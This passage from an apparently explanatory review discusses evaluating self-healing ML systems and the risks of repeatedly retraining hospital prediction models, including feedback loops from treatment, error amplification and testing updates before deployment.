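A diagnosis can be confident without being correct, as can Tent's predictions. Rauba and colleagues measure certainty by the entropy of the diagnosis, the same quantity that Tent minimises, and prove that the best possible diagnosis has zero entropy. The proof assumes that the system draws one cause according to its probability and then an action for that cause, so the expected risk is a weighted average over the causes. Suppose the actions for bad data would lead to a risk of 0.1 and those for overfitting to a risk of 0.3. A diagnosis of 50% each gives an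 average risk of 0.2, while putting all the weight on bad data gives 0.1. Putting all the weight on overfitting also gives zero entropy, but the risk is then 0.3.

The testing stage protects against this kind of mistake. H-LLM carries out an action only if it tests better than leaving the model unchanged, so a wrong diagnosis usually leaves the fault unrepaired rather than making the model worse. The same rule means false alarms do little harm. In the experiments, a more sensitive monitor led to higher accuracy after a fault, because H-LLM could reject unnecessary changes. Removing the testing stage made the results clearly worse.

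This makes success depend mostly on the test data. In the earlier example, a broken sensor makes 80% of the labels meaningless. If the labels are yes or no and the meaningless ones are random, a perfect model would match only 60% of all the labels (20% plus half of 80%), and a model that is really 75% accurate would match 55%. The 25-point gap between the models shrinks to five points, and with 100 test cases, the worse model would score higher about 15% of the time.

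More data would solve that problem because random errors average out, but systematic errors don't. Suppose a blood-sugar meter starts to read 20% too low, and the hospital uses the same meter to decide who has diabetes. The inputs and the labels then contain the same fault. A retrained model that reproduces the meter's mistakes would get an excellent test score, and the system would install it. Testing on a sample from before the fault avoids this common-mode failure, but the sample may be out of date if the patients have also changed.

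The independent reference could instead be a small set of recent cases confirmed by another instrument or a specialist. The system should also keep the old model so that engineers can undo a bad repair, much as RDumb restores the original weights.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation of self-healing is circular if it measures recovery only on faults that the developers had already prepared the system for. The result shows that the repairs work as intended, which is useful to know, but it says little about new faults. The overall recovery rate in service is

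overall rate = k × (rate for known faults) + (1 − k) × (rate for new faults)

where k is the share of faults that the system already knows. As an invented example, suppose a system recovers from 93% of known faults and 10% of new ones. If 70% of the faults in service are known, it recovers from about 68% overall. If only half are known, the figure is about 52%. A test on known faults would report 93% in both cases.

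Aribe and Oracion (2026), in *When web apps heal themselves*, report that their system for web applications recovered from 93.2% of injected faults, such as crashed services, memory leaks and lost database connections. They trained the system to diagnose faults using 10,000 labelled log entries from 20 fault scenarios, and wrote the recovery rules in advance. They tested it on 20 scenarios, apparently the same ones. They acknowledge that the log data may limit how well the results apply to unseen faults.

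The alternatives succeeded nearly as often as the system. People following written instructions succeeded in 90% of cases and Kubernetes, a widely used program that restarts failed services, in 92%, compared with 93.2% for the system. With 20 scenarios and five runs of each, the gap between Kubernetes and the system amounts to about one run. The gain in speed is more convincing. The system recovered in 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 for Kubernetes and 9.0 for people. Recovery also became 18.6% faster over five rounds of feedback, but some improvement is expected when a system faces the same faults repeatedly.

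H-LLM has no fixed list of repairs, so it could in principle handle a fault that nobody foresaw. The experiments test this only partly, because the researchers chose faults that change the numbers in ways a data summary can reveal. Press and colleagues were more careful and chose RDumb's reset interval using corruptions they had set aside. A similar test for self-healing would leave entire types of fault out of the rules, training logs and prompts, and report the recovery rate for those types separately. Ideally, a different team would choose these faults, since developers tend to think of the same faults when they write the rules and the tests.

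The experiments with H-LLM and the web applications took place in simulations or on test machines. Aribe and Oracion drew their list of faults partly from the logs of three live web systems, which makes the faults more realistic but doesn't show how the repairs would work in those systems. To measure recovery in a live service, a team would have to count every fault, including those the monitor missed and those people repaired before the system reacted. It would also have to check each repair days later, because a restart can clear a leaking program's memory within seconds and count as a success, although the leak is still there and the program will fail again.

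## Repeated retraining of hospital prediction models

Hospitals use models to predict, for example, which patients will die, deteriorate or need a bed. When such a model loses accuracy, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer records. Unlike the adaptation without labels in the previous section, retraining uses recorded outcomes. But a model that influences treatment also influences those outcomes, so the retrained model learns partly from the effects of the earlier one.

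### How fixed models lose accuracy

A fixed model reflects the patients, treatments and record-keeping of the period its training data came from, and all three change. During the first wave of COVID-19, sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily turned them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Health Imaging's *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance* describes a deployed algorithm that searched radiology reports for follow-up recommendations and became less accurate over time.

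Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied this decay more systematically by combining four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, share prices and delays at outpatient clinics. They trained each model on one year of data and tested it on later data, repeating this with thousands of random dates. Accuracy declined as the models aged in 91% of the 128 combinations. Only 16 combinations used hospital data. The paper gives no numerical threshold for decline, so the 91% figure does not indicate how severe the decay was.

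Models could fail without an abrupt change in the data. On one weather dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year before it began to fail, while a linear model remained accurate throughout. A hospital that retrains only when its incoming data change could therefore miss a decline. A rise in the model's errors is a better trigger, but measuring errors requires knowing the actual outcomes.

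### Retraining schedules at two Australian hospitals

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared nine retraining schedules with a fixed model at Perth Children's Hospital. The model estimates each child's probability of admission on arrival at the emergency department, and the sum of these probabilities gives the number of beds needed that day. The team used records of about 409,000 visits to simulate five years of operation.

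The table shows results for some of the schedules. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted child above a randomly chosen child who went home.

| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

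The hospital admitted about 38 children a day, so an error of 7.7 beds is substantial. By 2024 the fixed model's error had reached 10.6 beds, compared with 1.8 for weekly retraining. Monthly retraining was about as accurate as weekly and used a quarter of the computation. One retraining would take only about five minutes on the team's hardware, so computing time is a weak reason to retrain much less often than monthly.

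AUROC hardly changed because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. If every probability is too low by a similar proportion, the ranking stays the same but the predicted number of beds is too small. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing the rest of the model, might have corrected much of the error, but the team did not test it separately.

The same group's *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) covers a general hospital near Perth. Retraining every three or six months cut the average bed error from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5, with no clear difference between the two schedules. The error still grew over the six simulated years, even as AUROC improved. One possible reason is that each retraining used all earlier records, so recent changes had little weight. The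 second study's error on the training data was only 0.04 beds, which suggests that overestimates and underestimates on different days cancel out, so the bed errors at the two hospitals aren't directly comparable.

Both studies replayed past records, so no doctor saw the predictions. The studies are good evidence that retraining helps when a model doesn't affect the outcomes it learns from. It is reasonable to assume no such effect for a model that counts beds, but not for one whose alarms lead to treatment.

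### How a useful model spoils its own training data

Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients in a group would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 40 of those 50 (80%), and treatment prevents deterioration in 24 of the 40 (60%). The hospital's records show 26 patients deteriorating, so a model retrained on these records estimates the group's risk at 26%. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the new model stops flagging the group, and the deterioration rate returns to 50%. A later retraining may detect the higher rate and restore the alarms, but only after patients have come to harm.

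Keeping older records delays the problem. If every period has the same number of patients, the average of one untreated period at 50% and one treated period at 26% is 38%, still above the 30% threshold. The average drops below 30% only after six treated periods.

An ordinary test against recent records would not reveal the mistake, because the retrained model's estimate of 26% matches those records exactly, while the original model's 50% appears to be almost double the correct figure. Liley, Emerson and colleagues describe this problem for scores that already guide treatment in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021).

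Treatment effects in hospital records can mislead a model even if the records predate the use of any model. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) cites a system that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The records did show lower risk for these patients, probably because hospitals treated them more intensively, but acting on the system's rating would have been dangerous.

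### The intensive-care simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated this feedback with 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, gives most of the details. The models used demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results.

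In the first scenario, a hospital repeatedly retrains a model that predicts death:

1. The researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length and trained the model on one period.
2. They applied it to the next period. For a share of the correct alarms, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if treatment had worked.
3. They retrained the model with these changes in place and set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths.
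4. They measured its performance and repeated the process.

The share in step 2 is the effective intervention rate. It combines adherence and treatment effect, because an alarm counts only if staff follow it and the patient survives as a result. The simulated rates ranged from 0 to 75%. In the invented group above, the rate is 60%.

In the second scenario, a model that predicts acute kidney injury is already in use when the hospital develops a new model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death, so using the first model changes the second one's training data. Of 1,074 deaths in those data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. An effective intervention rate of 5% removed 18 of these deaths, and a rate of 50% removed 185.

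In the third scenario, both models run at once, and staff act on their predictions in random order. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the simulation treats the other prediction as invalid. Here the researchers varied only how often staff followed the predictions.

| Scenario | Measure | Without intervention | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, after one update | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 (at 5%) | – |
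| Retraining, average of all updates | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 (at 5%) | 0.41 (at 50%) |
| New model after a kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 (at 5%) | 0.54 (at 50%) |
| Two models at once, kidney injury | Valid and correct predictions | 0.45 | 0.44 (at 10%) | 0.33 (at 75%) |
| Two models at once, death | Valid and correct predictions | 0.49 | 0.49 (at 10%) | 0.35 (at 75%) |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raises no alarm. A fall from 0.44 to 0.27 means false alarms rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The published summary gives the relative loss, 39%, while the absolute loss is 17 percentage points. Performance largely stabilised after two or three updates.

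The loss is surprisingly large for an intervention rate of 5%, which prevents fewer than one death in 20. Part of it may come from how the researchers simulated neglect. They also changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly left unflagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model flags 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. It leaves 396 of the 900 survivors unflagged, and neglect turns about four of those into deaths. The simulation therefore adds nearly as many deaths as it removes, and it adds them among patients who looked healthy. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the retrained model may have to lower its threshold, which causes more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

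The simulation also compares the retrained model with one retrained on unaffected records, which a real hospital wouldn't have. The hospital has to choose between retraining the model and leaving it alone, and the main results don't show which is better. The third scenario depends heavily on its definition of validity, since many treatments change a patient's condition too little to make another prediction useless.

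The researchers tried two remedies for the first two scenarios. One added an input recording whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction about the patient, and the other left patients out of the training data if staff had acted. Neither fully restored performance. The remedies did little to improve specificity in the first scenario and made no noticeable difference at high intervention rates in the second. Vaid and colleagues conclude that no updating method seems to work everywhere. According to ACP Internist, they advise developers to simulate the updating strategy at each hospital.

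### False alarms that become labels

False alarms can also corrupt the records. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly labels a patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. Retraining on such records reinforces the mistake and makes the model overestimate risk, whereas prevented deaths make it underestimate risk.

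Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. If every false alarm led to a death, the records would show 280 deaths. Adam and colleagues simulate this worst case in most of their tests. It amounts to treatment without any human judgement. If only 5% of false alarms led to a death, there would be nine additional deaths instead of 180.

The team updated models every year on about 31,000 intensive-care records. When they chose the alarm threshold that gave the best initial score, the false-alarm rate was 19% and the model got worse over time. A threshold with a 9% false-alarm rate gave better long-term performance. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression, because it could fit the corrupted outcomes more closely.

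The effect of frequent updates depended on whether the team kept old data. When it kept all records, in a test on income data, updating more often made no significant difference. When it trained only on a sliding window of recent records, frequent updates did more harm, because corrupted outcomes made up a larger share of the training data. This conflicts with the finding at the general hospital near Perth, where old records may have kept the model from adapting. A short window lets a model adapt to real changes faster, but it also gives more weight to outcomes that the model has influenced.

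On the intensive-care data, the most effective remedy was to drop every patient the model had flagged from the retraining data. This can make risk estimates less accurate when alarms prevent harm. In the invented group, dropping the 40 flagged patients leaves 60, of whom 10 deteriorate. The retrained model would then estimate a risk of 17%, even further from the true 50%. A hospital therefore needs to know which way its alarms change outcomes before it chooses a remedy.

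### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Retraining can fail even when the recorded outcomes are correct. In catastrophic forgetting, a model overwrites what it learned earlier as it learns from new data. For instance, a model updated only on winter patients might become worse at recognising heatstroke. Testing each new version on a stored set of older cases would reveal this decline.

Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which a network trained on many tasks in succession becomes worse at learning new ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found severe losses in a test with thousands of image-recognition tasks. It proposes continual backpropagation, which adds to ordinary training by continually resetting selected parts of the network. Engineers can detect the problem by training a fresh network on the same new data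 and checking whether it learns better than the old one.

Both problems arise mainly when training continues from the old weights. A hospital can largely avoid them by training a new model from scratch on all its records, which is practical when training takes five minutes. This does not remove the feedback through treatment, because that feedback is in the records.

### Testing an update before it replaces the old model

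A retrained model should replace the current one only if it does better on data not used to train or choose it. Developers often try many candidates, and the best test score may be due to luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) calls an update a false improvement if it beats the current model in validation but not on new data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better in validation were false improvements. The share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of at most half a percentage point, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

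The BRIDGE test reduces this risk by dividing the labelled data into three parts. It chooses the best candidate on two parts and evaluates it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for evaluation. It accepts the update only if the lower end of the uncertainty range for the gain exceeds a fixed minimum. Otherwise, the current model stays in use. This cut false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates.

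In 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero, but the tasks came from only six sources, and the confidence interval across those sources includes the possibility of no reduction. The evaluation used past data. A strict test also rejects some real improvements, although that is probably acceptable for a model that still works.

Repeated testing can also let a model gradually get worse as approval errors accumulate, which *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) calls "bio-creep". If each test wrongly approves 5% of harmful updates, the chance of approving at least one of 20 harmful updates is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Small losses can add up too if each update only has to be almost as good as the last. Comparing every candidate with the original model as well as the current one would reveal such a decline.

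An average can also hide harm to particular patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated update that added laboratory results to a model for emergency patients. The model lists the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk of admission. Overall, the updated list included more of the patients who were later admitted. But it included only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% after retraining with only the old inputs. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

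Patients without results had dropped below patients whose results indicated a high risk. Separate alarm thresholds for the two groups recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside. An acceptance test should therefore report results for each important group, including patients with missing data.

None of these tests can correct outcomes that the old model has changed. In the invented group, BRIDGE could accept the harmful update, because the recorded outcomes favour the estimate of 26%. A silent trial, which runs a new model without showing its predictions to staff, doesn't reveal the feedback either, because its hidden predictions don't affect treatment.

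### Recording treatments and keeping a way back

To account for the effect of its own treatment on outcomes, a hospital has to record each alarm, whether staff followed it and what treatment the patient received. In the invented group, 16 of the 40 flagged patients deteriorated despite treatment. If a clinical trial has shown that treatment prevents deterioration in 60% of patients who would otherwise deteriorate, these 16 are the remaining 40%, so 16 / 0.4 = 40 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment. Adding the 10 patients the model missed gives the true figure of 50. The hospital can't calculate this number from its records without a reliable estimate of the treatment effect.

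Withholding a random 5% of alarms would measure the untreated risk directly, but among 1,000 patients like those in the invented group, staff would not see 20 correct alarms, and about 12 more patients would deteriorate. Adam and colleagues propose a less drastic check, in which doctors record their own opinion before and immediately after they see the prediction, for a small random sample of patients. Without hiding any alarms, this shows how much the model influences decisions.

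To switch back quickly after a bad update, staff need the old model, its alarm threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. It helps to set the conditions for switching back in advance, such as a certain rise in missed deteriorations. Switching back does not change the patient records, however. Vaid and colleagues warn that outcomes influenced by predictions stay there permanently, so the next retraining will still learn from them unless the hospital has recorded which ones they are.
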